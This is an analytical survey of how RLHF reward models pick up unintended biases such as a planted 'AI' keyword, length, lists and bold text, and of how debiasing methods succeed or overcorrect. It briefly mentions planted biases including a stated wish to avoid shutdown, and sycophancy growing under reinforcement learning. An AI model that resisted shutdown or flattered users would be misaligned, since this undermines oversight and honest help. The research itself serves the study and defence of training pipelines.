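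## Can a reward model acquire a bias that the labellers do not have?

A reward model can learn to favour a feature that its labellers ignore, or even dislike, if that feature tends to appear in the responses they prefer for other reasons. In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the unwanted preference into the labels. In the keyword experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, the labels instead reflected a judge's view of quality, and the reward model learned to prefer answers with the keyword even though the judge preferred answers without it.

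### A judge that disliked the keyword

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the language model that would write the responses, on two kinds of answer. The good answers were accurate and safe and used the word "AI" in almost every sentence. The poor answers told the user to do something harmful, with no warning, and never mentioned AI. This gap in quality is much wider than the usual difference between two chatbot answers.

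The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from Anthropic-HH. GPT-4.1 ranked each prompt's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers became the chosen and rejected responses. To check that the result did not depend on GPT-4.1, the researchers also had 20 crowdworkers pick the best and worst of four answers, which gave 993 usable prompts.

| Which response contained "AI" | Labels from GPT-4.1 | Labels from people |
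|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |
| Conditional rate for "AI" | 99.7% | 96.5% |

In GPT-4.1's labels, the keyword appeared only in the chosen response about 2,110 times and only in the rejected response about six times.

When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. The paper concludes that GPT-4.1 has no bias toward the keyword, but this result shows a preference against it, perhaps because an answer that keeps mentioning AI for no reason is slightly worse.

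### Weaker than the data, opposite to the judge

The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's labels and tested it on 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a neutral answer and a similar answer that used "AI" often. The reward model scored the answer that used "AI" often higher in 76.9% of these pairs, by 0.61 points on average.

The conditional rate of 99.7% in the data would justify a bonus of 5.8 points for the keyword version, and the reward model learned about a tenth of that. Even this small bonus reverses the preference of the judge, GPT-4.1, which chose the keyword version in at most 20.6% of similar pairs. Both comparisons are valid, but only the comparison with the judge shows whether the reward model has the same preference as the judge. It is also more secure, because a difference in direction does not depend on the scale of the scores.

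The reward model seems to have learned to score answers mostly on quality. Among the fine-tuned model's answers, those with the keyword averaged 6.57 points and those without it averaged −1.91, a gap of 8.5 points. Adding the keyword to an otherwise similar answer raised the score by only 0.61 points, or 7% of that gap. This comparison is rough, because the keyword may have a larger effect in the kind of answer the reward model was trained on. But it explains why the copy was weak. Quality already predicted most of the labels, so the keyword could improve the predictions only a little. The keyword still had some effect on the score, and only about six examples in the labels counted against it.

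A win rate can also be above 50% before any bias is planted, as the 57.5% baseline for bold text showed. To check this for the keyword, the researchers tested four public reward models that had not been trained on the labels, and these scored the keyword version higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of the pairs. The test pairs therefore don't favour the keyword, and the new labels are the likely source of the experimental model's preference. The public models are not a perfect control, because their pretrained networks and training data differ from those of the experimental model. DPO gave nearly the same result as the separate reward model, with an implicit score that favoured the keyword version in 74.4% of the pairs.

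### Weakening the link with quality

If the keyword gained its bonus because it appeared in better answers, breaking the link between keyword and quality should remove the bonus. The researchers prepared two more language models to test this. To make the link weak, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the poor answers to include "AI" while improving them only slightly. To make it negligible, they had it write answers with and without the keyword to the same neutral standard. The last column of the table gives the share of answers containing "AI", first when the reward model had one answer to choose from and then when it had 16.

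| Link with quality | Only the chosen response had "AI" | Only the rejected response had it | Conditional rate | Keyword rate, best of 1 → best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% | 20% → 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% | no increase |

Even when the keyword was only weakly linked to quality, it still won 97% of the time in the labels. One reason is that each pair compared the best of four answers with the worst. Suppose an answer with the keyword beats one without it 70% of the time, and each prompt has two of each. If the rankings follow the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and we keep only the pairs where the best and worst answers differ in the keyword, the keyword wins 83% of them. Building a dataset from the extremes of a ranking can therefore make a modest association look much stronger.

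When the link was negligible, the conditional rate fell below 50% because, with quality equal, the judge's dislike of the keyword showed up in the labels. The paper doesn't report matched-pair results for these two reward models, so the evidence that their learned preferences also changed comes from best-of-N sampling.

### Good answers carried the keyword with them

The keyword became much more common once the researchers optimised against the reward model. The fine-tuned model used it in 19.4% of answers to test prompts before PPO or DPO, and in nearly all of them afterwards. In a version built on Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-16 sampling raised the rate from 24.4% to 78.2%. The researchers also tried nine other biases in place of the keyword, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and expressions of a wish to avoid shutdown. Best-of-N sampling made all nine more common.

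In the main experiment, the language model linked the keyword to quality mainly for prompts that contained a certain phrase. When the researchers dropped this condition, the keyword rate rose from 45.4% with one answer to 65.0% with two, 81.6% with four and 97.2% with 16. These rates are close to the maximum. If each answer had an independent 45.4% chance of containing the keyword, choosing a keyword answer whenever one was available would give 70% with two answers and 91% with four.

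These rates are weak evidence of the reward model's own bias, because best-of-N sampling with the four public reward models also made the keyword more common. One of them, from the Skywork family, scored the keyword version 4.5 points lower on the matched pairs. But among the fine-tuned model's own answers, it scored those with the keyword 31 points higher because they were much better. Best-of-N sampling can therefore select answers containing "AI" even when the reward model penalises the word, if the only good answers contain it.

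To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers needed a language model whose better answers did not mention AI more often. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and checked them with a public reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers instead of the best of 4 slightly lowered the keyword rate in both, so choosing better answers did not favour the keyword. They then trained reward models on the original keyword labels and ran PPO. When each language model's answers were best, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

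This is the best evidence that the learned preference can affect a language model on its own, but the effect is much smaller than the rise to nearly 100% in the main experiment. If this test used 500 prompts, as elsewhere in the paper, Llama's increase is from 55 answers to 75, which is close to what chance could produce. PPO also often makes answers longer, which gives them more chances to mention AI. Running PPO against a reward model trained on labels without the keyword association would show how much of the rise this explains.

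### Does 5% of the data suffice?

The researchers also mixed the keyword pairs into ordinary Anthropic-HH data, so that pairs in which only the chosen response had the keyword made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the total. Best-of-N sampling made the keyword more common only at 5%, where the increase was about as large as with the original labels. The paper concludes that even a small share of biased examples can induce the bias.

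In the added pairs, however, the preferred answers contained "AI" and were also safe and accurate, while the rejected answers urged the user to do something harmful. If the researchers sampled from the same fine-tuned model as before, a reward model that had learned only to reject the harmful answers would have raised the keyword rate just as the public reward models did. Matched pairs could show whether the reward model learned to favour "AI" or only to reject harmful answers, but the paper doesn't report them for the mixtures.

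### Methods meant to prevent shortcuts

*Alignment Tampering* also tests three methods for making reward models more robust. InfoRM limits how much information about a response can reach the score, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected response comes from a different prompt. The table gives their results on the same matched pairs.

| Reward model | Matched-pair win rate for "AI" | Average gap in points | Gap divided by spread of scores |
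|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.27 | 0.15 |

WARM gave the keyword almost the same bonus as the ordinary model did, but much more consistently, so its win rate was 20 percentage points higher. Only RRM, the one method of the three that changes the data, clearly reduced the preference. Its extra pairs supplied counterexamples, which lowered the conditional rate from 99.7% to 71.5%. The learned gap fell by more than half, which suggests that the reward model was responding to the association in the data.

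PPO against RRM still raised the keyword rate to as much as 67%, and the resulting answers beat the original model's only 70% of the time. With WARM, the answers won more than 90% of the time, but nearly all of them contained the keyword.

Repeating the whole process also slowed learning. In each of four further rounds, the researchers added pairs written by the best language model from the previous round. That model used "AI" in nearly every answer, so by the last round both responses contained it in 64.5% of pairs. The share with the keyword only in the chosen response fell from 41.2% to 16.9%. PPO made the keyword common much more slowly, and quality also improved more slowly. The paper attributes the keyword's slower spread to less biased data, but the conditional rate was still 99.8%. Pairs with "AI" in both responses slow learning, as do pairs with no list in either response, but they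 don't change the conclusion that the labels support.

### Labels that carry no information

In Wu's label-swapping test, reward still correlated with length at 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Those labels show no overall preference, so the correlation must have come from something other than the labels. Wu compares it with 0.16 for the original labels and concludes that a reward model trained on pure noise orders responses by length.

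The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores follow a straight line as length increases, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the responses by score and by length. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with no labels swapped, 0.22 at both 10% and 20%, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%. By this measure, a reward model trained on noise was no more correlated with length than one trained on the original labels. The Spearman correlation peaked at 50%, but Wu shows its other values only in a plot, so the size of the increase is unclear. Even at 0.39, ranking by length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranking by score.

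Some correlation with length is unsurprising even when the labels carry no information. A pretrained network probably represents length strongly, so the random weights in a new output layer could easily make the scores rise or fall with it. The labels give no other feature a consistent effect on the scores, so even a tiny slope could have a large effect on the ranking. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the score differences, so it wouldn't show that the slope was tiny. Wu notes that the scores were compressed toward zero at this level.

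If this explanation is right, the direction should vary between runs, and some reward models should favour short responses. Wu trained five DeBERTa models and three Gemma models at each level, but doesn't say which of them the length figures describe. A positive correlation in one run would be little evidence either way. If all eight runs favoured longer responses, a shared cause such as pretraining would be more plausible than chance, which would produce that result only 1 time in 256.

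The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 as swaps went from 0% to 30% is more informative, because both figures are Pearson correlations. The scores followed length more closely even though the swaps weakened any preference for length in the labels. One possible reason is that noise acts like a loss of data. Swapping 30% of the labels shrinks a mild preference to 40% of its size, so the 160,800 pairs carry about as much information about it as 26,000 unswapped pairs would. Marty and colleagues' theory of learning as data compression predicts that a network with less information will rely more on simple features. Alternatively, the effect of length may not have grown, and length may have accounted for more of the variation because quality affected the scores less. Under either explanation, a reward model can depend relatively more on length even when its labels favour length less.

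Choosing answers with the noise-trained model did no better than picking at random. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and judged the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing the best of the 64 with that same model raised the average score by 0.335 points.

### Why correct labels can still teach a shortcut

Random labels are an extreme case because they give the network nothing useful to learn. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues simulated labels that carry information, but none about the irrelevant features. Each response has a hidden quality q, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels depend only on q, following the Bradley-Terry model with 4q as the score.

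The reward model takes 20 numbers for each response, ten core features and ten irrelevant ones, and learns a weighted sum of them. It is not given q. Both groups of features track quality with some random error and are equally informative in the training data. The only difference is that the irrelevant features may stop tracking quality later.

After training on 1,000 pairs, the reward model agreed with the labels 86.0% of the time when the irrelevant features were correlated with quality, as they were in training. Agreement fell to 71.0% when that correlation was removed. A model that had ignored those features would have scored the same in both tests.

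A smaller version with one feature of each kind shows why the reward model learned to use irrelevant features. Let the core feature be x = 2q + error and the irrelevant feature be y = 2q + error, where q is quality and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of quality is 0.4x from x alone and 0.22x + 0.22y from both features, because averaging two imperfect measurements cancels some of the error. The irrelevant feature gets as much weight as the core one, even though no label depended on it. The table shows the expected agreement with the labels in this smaller version.

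| Reward model | y tracks quality, as in training | y is unrelated to quality | y tracks quality in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x and y equally | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| Uses only x | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The first two figures in the top row closely match those from the full simulation. This suggests that the trained model predicted its labels about as well as possible, and that better training would not have stopped it relying on y. Relying on y gains 3 percentage points when the training conditions hold and loses 12 when they don't.

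Removing the shortcut should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat under training conditions. Moya and colleagues tested this by adding 500 randomly labelled ties. Agreement rose from 71.0% to 81.1% when the irrelevant features carried no information, and fell from 86.0% to 84.2% under training conditions.

More data of the same kind does not help, because it only lets the network estimate the same weights more precisely. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post on related work, describes this in a small neural network. When the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong answer, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% by 32,000 pairs.

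This is compatible with the idea that more data weakens shortcuts, because the two apply to different situations. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, the error in the core features is fixed, so more data cannot reveal quality more clearly. In real text, a mistake in a proof is present in the text itself, and a network with more data might learn to find it.

### When would the irrelevant feature get no weight?

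In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues prove that a model trained on preferences will generally give weight to irrelevant features, even with unlimited data. The exceptions show what causes the problem. With one core feature and one irrelevant feature, and small score gaps, their solution reduces to

weight on the irrelevant feature = 2(C × m₂ − K × m₁) / (C × S − K²)

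Here m₁ and m₂ are the average differences between chosen and rejected responses in the core and irrelevant features, C and S are the average squared differences, and K is the average product of the two differences. When K is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one for a feature unrelated to quality.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero weight. It may be more common in chosen responses (m₂), or it may be correlated with the core feature (K). These effects cancel, and the weight is zero, when m₂ / m₁ = K / C. The feature is then more common in chosen responses by exactly the amount its correlation with the core feature would predict, so it adds no further information.

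The irrelevant feature gets no weight if labellers respond only to the core feature and the network can measure that feature exactly. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight w on the core feature, then for small gaps m₁ = wC / 2 and m₂ = wK / 2, so the numerator of the fraction is zero however strongly the two features are correlated. In the version with x and y, the network has only an imperfect measurement of quality, C and S are 10, and K is 8. The irrelevant feature would get no weight if its average difference, m₂, were 0.8 times m₁, but the two are equal, so it gets a positive weight.

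According to the blog post, ordinary training will put weight on whether a response "looks good" even if the labels perfectly match its quality. This is right if the network can judge appearance more easily than quality, which is probably common, but a correlation between the two is not enough on its own. Shapira and colleagues' result that reward modelling copies preferences exactly is consistent with this, because it assumes a network that can represent any set of scores.

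A commenter on the post raised a different case, in which labellers judge responses quickly and reward the ones that look good at a glance. The reward model would then put nearly all its weight on appearance because appearance determined the labels. In this case, the labellers have the bias and the reward model learns it from them. The commenter suggested using more careful judgments to find pairs of responses that are about equally good. The post's reply accepts this but adds that training on such ties can only reduce the weight on first impressions, and can't correct mistakes that the careful judges also make.

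## What happens when a real bias is taken out of the labels?

If a reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers, the labels are an obvious possible cause. A developer can test this by removing the bias from the labels and training again. Researchers have tried this mostly with length and formatting. The results are harder to interpret than those of planting experiments, because every way of removing a bias also changes something else in the data.

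### Five ways to reach an even split

Suppose labellers preferred the longer response in 5,500 of 10,000 pairs, and a developer wants the labels to favour neither length. The quickest method is to flip 500 of those 5,500 labels at random. This gives an even split but reverses many correct judgments. If labellers with no preference for length would have split evenly, length bias caused about 500 of the 5,500 labels, so each random flip has a one in eleven chance of correcting an error. On average, the flips correct 45 labels and make 455 correct ones wrong, which raises the number of wrong labels from 500 to 910. If the longer response really was better in those 5,500 pairs, all 500 flips introduce errors.

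Balancing introduces no false labels. The developer drops 1,000 of the pairs that the longer response won. This removes a tenth of the data and leaves 4,500 pairs that the longer response won and 4,500 that the shorter one won. The table compares the effect of balancing with that of random flips.

| Chance that labellers pick the longer response | After random flips | Shift in points | After balancing | Shift in points |
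|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | −0.11 | 8.3% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 45.5% | −0.18 | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 90% | 81.8% | −0.69 | 88.0% | −0.20 |
| 99% | 90.0% | −2.40 | 98.8% | −0.20 |

Randomly flipping labels to remove a length bias penalises long responses most when they are clearly better. Planting a bias by flipping has the opposite pattern, helping the favoured responses most when they are clearly worse. Balancing subtracts the same 0.20 points however the long response compares in quality, and a Bradley-Terry model can fit that constant shift exactly.

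If many responses lack a feature, such as bold text, the developer can delete every pair that contains it. This doesn't work for length, because the two responses in almost every pair differ in length.

Another option is to add pairs in which the response with the feature loses. For length, adding 1,000 pairs in which the shorter response wins gives longer and shorter responses 5,500 wins each and keeps every original judgment. But the added pairs are usually artificial, and a network that can recognise them may apply the correction only to similar pairs.

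Finally, the developer can remove the feature, such as bold text, and have the responses judged again. If the response that originally had bold text still wins more often, then bold text accompanies something else that labellers value. Of these methods, only this one can distinguish a taste for bold text from such a correlation. But it requires new labels, and it is hard to apply to length because shortening a response usually removes content. None of the experiments below used it.

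### Balancing lengths in three datasets

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran an early test of balancing with reward models built on Llama-7B. They used three datasets labelled in very different ways. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for the rejected one, so no labellers were needed.

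The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of ten tokens. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs where it was longer until the two counts matched. The correlations in the table are between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
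| Longer response wins, original labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, original → balanced | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, original → balanced | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

Balancing removed the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD.

The balanced WebGPT reward model's lack of bias is weak evidence that the labels had caused the bias, because the model's accuracy of 52.6% was barely better than guessing. The Stack result is stronger evidence, because the balanced reward model could still identify many of the preferred answers without relying on length. A language model trained against this reward model with PPO wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary PPO. Simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

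A reward model's accuracy can fall after balancing even if it judges quality as well as before, because a biased model gets credit for its bias when the test labels also favour longer responses. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) show this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by splitting their test pairs according to which response was longer. They left the labels unchanged and trained a small network to learn how the reward model's scores depended on length, then used a penalty to reduce the correlation between the scores and the learned curve.

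| Test pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary → corrected | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 67.3% |
| Preferred response is longer | 80.7% → 73.6% | 80.9% → 69.1% |
| Preferred response is shorter | 56.9% → 65.7% | 47.6% → 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on pairs with a short winner rose by 9 and 19 points. Splitting the Stack results the same way would show how much of the eight-point drop came from losing a shortcut and how much from losing the ability to judge answers.

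### Do a few easy pairs dominate?

To find out why length biases emerge even after balancing, Singhal and colleagues measured how far the preferred response outscored the rejected one in each training pair, averaged over several passes through the data. Most averages were close to zero, so the reward models had learned little about most pairs. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got right by a large margin, and the model had nearly always favoured the longer response in pairs it got confidently wrong. The researchers suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs that fit the rule "longer is better".

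This pattern shows that confident predictions followed length, but not that the easy pairs caused the bias. Any reward model with a large length bonus, wherever the bonus came from, would be confidently right when the longer response won and confidently wrong when it lost.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained reward models without the easy pairs. They kept about half of each dataset, choosing pairs on which a first reward model had low confidence. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three, most on Stack, from 70% to 59.5%. If a few easy pairs were the main source of the bias, removing them should have lowered the correlation more on WebGPT and RLCD.

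### Deleting every formatted pair

*From Lists to Emojis* tests deletion on the natural preference for bold text and lists in UltraFeedback. The researchers removed every pair in which a response used either format, which eliminated 57% of the data. They also tested a method that keeps all the pairs and changes the reward model instead. In the table, benchmark accuracy is the simple average of the four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

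| Reward model | Matched-pair win rate, bold | Matched-pair win rate, lists | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Trained after deletion | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

After the formatted pairs were deleted, the win rates for bold text and lists were both indistinguishable from 50% with 200 test pairs. This is good evidence that the formatted pairs were the main source of the preference. The reward model was built on Llama-3-8B-it, which uses bold text and lists heavily in its own answers, but the reward model's scores showed no preference for either format.

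Benchmark accuracy fell by six points. The paper plausibly attributes this to the much smaller dataset, but deletion also changed what kind of answers remained. Deleting a random 57% of pairs would show how much of the loss came from size alone. Deletion also leaves the reward model without any examples in which a formatted response loses. Planting just 100 new list pairs was enough to bring back a clear preference.

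The two-score model splits the reward into a quality score and a format score, and trains their sum to fit the labels. An extra loss term pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of bold words or list items toward zero, and the format score's correlation up. After training, the developer uses only the quality score.

This was difficult for bold text because it is so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. In the first version, accuracy on the benchmark's chat questions fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. The researchers then grouped the formatted pairs together and skipped the extra term for batches without formatting, which brought accuracy back up to 98.0%.

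The final two-score model removed the preference as thoroughly as deletion did, with no loss of average accuracy. However, the researchers excluded benchmark pairs in which only one response used a list. A list might make an answer better in those pairs, and a quality score that ignores lists is most likely to be wrong on them.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected trained reward models by fine-tuning them on new pairs. To make these, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. They kept the labels the same, so the preferred response was good and plain, while the rejected one was worse and full of jargon. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

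The reward models and the human voters differed in how often they preferred the response with the feature, but the average gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The average miscalibration rate, which is how often the models disagreed with the majority of voters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average RewardBench accuracy was essentially unchanged.

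The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred lists about as often as the voters did, and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

The training labels show how easily this can happen. Lists won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one response had a list. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses for every 1,000 of these would produce an even split. For jargon, which won 54.4%, it would take only 88. Adding more than that would plant a preference against the feature. If the aim is to match people who like lists, lists should still win more than half of the pairs, so even 310 would be too many.

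The new pairs may still have a weaker effect than we would expect from these numbers. The response with jargon had already lost before the rewrite, so a network that detects the difference in quality can predict the label without penalising jargon. Pairs matched in quality would train the network more strongly against jargon.

*RRM*, published in September 2024, adds counterexamples without specifying which feature they target. For each prompt, it borrows the pairs of responses to two other prompts. A response written for the prompt always beats a borrowed one, even if labellers originally rejected it, and two borrowed responses count as a tie. Each original pair therefore yields eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties.

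Borrowed responses come from the same dataset, so on average they are as long as the responses that beat them. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs and half of the new ones, its overall win rate falls to 51%. The researchers took a random half of the new pairs, kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted badly, and ended up with 2.4 million training pairs instead of 700,000.

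Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The answers picked by best-of-64 sampling also became shorter, dropping from an average of 2,992 characters to 1,770.

Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2023, in which a rejected response was labeled better than a preferred response taken from another prompt. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so the response labeled better was often the shorter one. The correlation between score and length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On RLCD, this worked much better than balancing.

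*RRM* also offers a proof that a reward model trained on the enlarged dataset cannot be influenced by features unrelated to the prompt. This conclusion seems too strong, because the original pairs are still in the data and the longer response is still preferred in 60% of them. A flexible network could learn to prefer the on-topic response when the other is off topic, and the longer response when both are on topic. In the keyword experiment, this method reduced the learned preference by more than half but did not remove it.

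### When the correction goes too far

In Fein and colleagues' maths test, the newer reward models gave padded answers lower scores. The developers of these models had curated the data to discourage verbosity. The table shows each model's accuracy when the correct answer was concise and when it was padded, followed by the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

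| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

The AllenAI model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer was padded, yet its scores still rose with length on the general benchmark. A developer who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the model still favoured length and might add a larger correction. Both results can be true because longer answers on the benchmark may also be better, whereas padding a maths solution doesn't make it more correct.

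Curation can overcorrect even when it leaves the labels perfectly balanced. If the longer response should win 55% of the pairs and a developer balances the labels so that it wins 50%, the new labels imply a penalty of 0.20 points for length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, since a correlation of zero between length and reward may be the wrong goal.

### When another feature takes over

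Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Suppose length and lists are imperfect signs of quality, like the two features in the earlier simulation. If the developer removes every list from the data, the best weight on length rises from 0.22 to 0.40.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports a comparison in which one bias may similarly have replaced another. Park and colleagues had fine-tuned an existing reward model on data designed to counter several biases, but not formatting biases. After fine-tuning, the model's matched-pair win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. This is only weak evidence of substitution, because the new data may simply have favoured lists.

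Lamparth and colleagues call the problem "reward bias substitution" and demonstrate it in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores several responses to each prompt against one another. They subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward model's scores, without changing the labels or retraining the reward model.

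With the largest penalty, the model's average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers ran four seeds per setting, and in the runs without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which indicates that the penalty caused both changes.

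It is less clear that the model became overconfident because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty directly discourages them. Shorter answers may also leave out the reasoning that helps a model recall a fact. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would show how much of the change is due to brevity.

Standard tests can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one or from an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on which language model the developer trains afterwards. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to show that a bias was removed without these side effects.

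They also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. Best-of-N sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the overall correlation does not show the bias that would affect its choices.

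### What a surviving bias can mean

If a reward model still favours length after the labels are neutralised, the labels may still be biased. Suppose labellers add 0.47 points for length, and the longer response is otherwise two points better in half the pairs and two points worse in the other half. The longer response then wins 55% of the time. Balancing the pairs to 50% subtracts 0.20 points, which leaves a bonus of 0.27. A reward model that fits the balanced labels perfectly will still give the longer of two equally good responses a 57% chance of winning. To remove the whole bonus, the developer would have to account for quality when balancing.

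Balancing can also be too coarse. Singhal and colleagues matched pairs by the difference in length, so a pair of answers with 20 and 40 tokens could offset a pair with 400 and 420. But Zhao and colleagues found that their reward model's scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. If the labels have a similar pattern, a preference for length among short answers could remain after balancing because an opposite preference among long answers cancels it in the total.

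A feature correlated with length is another possible explanation, and it may account for the result on RLCD. Responses written under an instruction to be unhelpful differ from the others in much more than length, and a reward model trained on balanced pairs can still learn those other differences. If helpful responses in the test set also tend to be longer, scores will rise with length even if the model doesn't reward length itself. Scoring matched pairs would show whether the model rewards length directly.

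The bias may instead come from the pretrained network. In that case, reward models built on different networks should differ in how much bias remains after training on the same neutralised labels, and the bias should shrink as the number of pairs grows. In the label-swapping test, scores followed length even though the labels carried no information, so balanced labels do not guarantee neutral scores.

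If the labels are balanced after controlling for quality and the bias still persists across networks, the learning procedure is more likely to be the cause. For example, the network may be using length as a proxy for quality that it cannot measure. Varying the amount of training, the regularisation and the network's ability to recognise quality would help test this.

If a length bias disappears after the labels are balanced, its cause is still uncertain. Balancing breaks the link between length and winning whether labellers liked long answers or long answers were better, so its success does not show that labellers were biased. It also does not show that the labels were the only source of the bias. If a pretrained network adds 0.3 points for length and the developer overcorrects the labels until training subtracts 0.3, the final score will look neutral even though the network and the labels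 are biased in opposite directions.

The most useful control is to delete the same number of pairs at random, regardless of length. If the bias fades just as much as it does with balancing, the smaller dataset was responsible rather than the balancing. If random deletion leaves the bias as strong as before but balancing removes it, the developer has good evidence that the imbalance in the labels helped sustain the bias.

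## Does the bias grow in the reward model or in the training that follows it?

Even when a reward model matches its labels exactly, the language model trained on its scores, called the policy, can become far more biased than the labels. "Amplification" can therefore mean either that the reward model favors a feature more strongly than the labels do, or that the policy uses the feature more often than it did before that training.

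A change in the policy's behaviour doesn't show which stage of training made the bias grow. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant increasingly tailored its feedback and answers to the user's opinions, but showed no clear trend in repeating users' mistakes. The reward model might have exaggerated the labellers' preference for agreement, or it might have copied that preference accurately and reinforcement learning then amplified it.

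### How a 60% preference becomes near-certain selection

Suppose a language model has two equally good answers to a prompt, one with a marker and one without, and gives each half the time. Labellers prefer the marked answer 60% of the time, and the reward model matches this preference exactly by scoring it 0.41 points higher. A developer who always picks the higher-scoring of the two will pick the marked one every time. In best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, an unmarked answer is chosen only if all N are unmarked, so the marked share rises to 75% with two samples, 94% with four and over 99.9% with 16.

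*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy trained only to maximise reward always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51% and the reward model reflects the split perfectly.

PPO limits this with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, then

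new odds of the marked answer = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the faithful 0.41-point gap.

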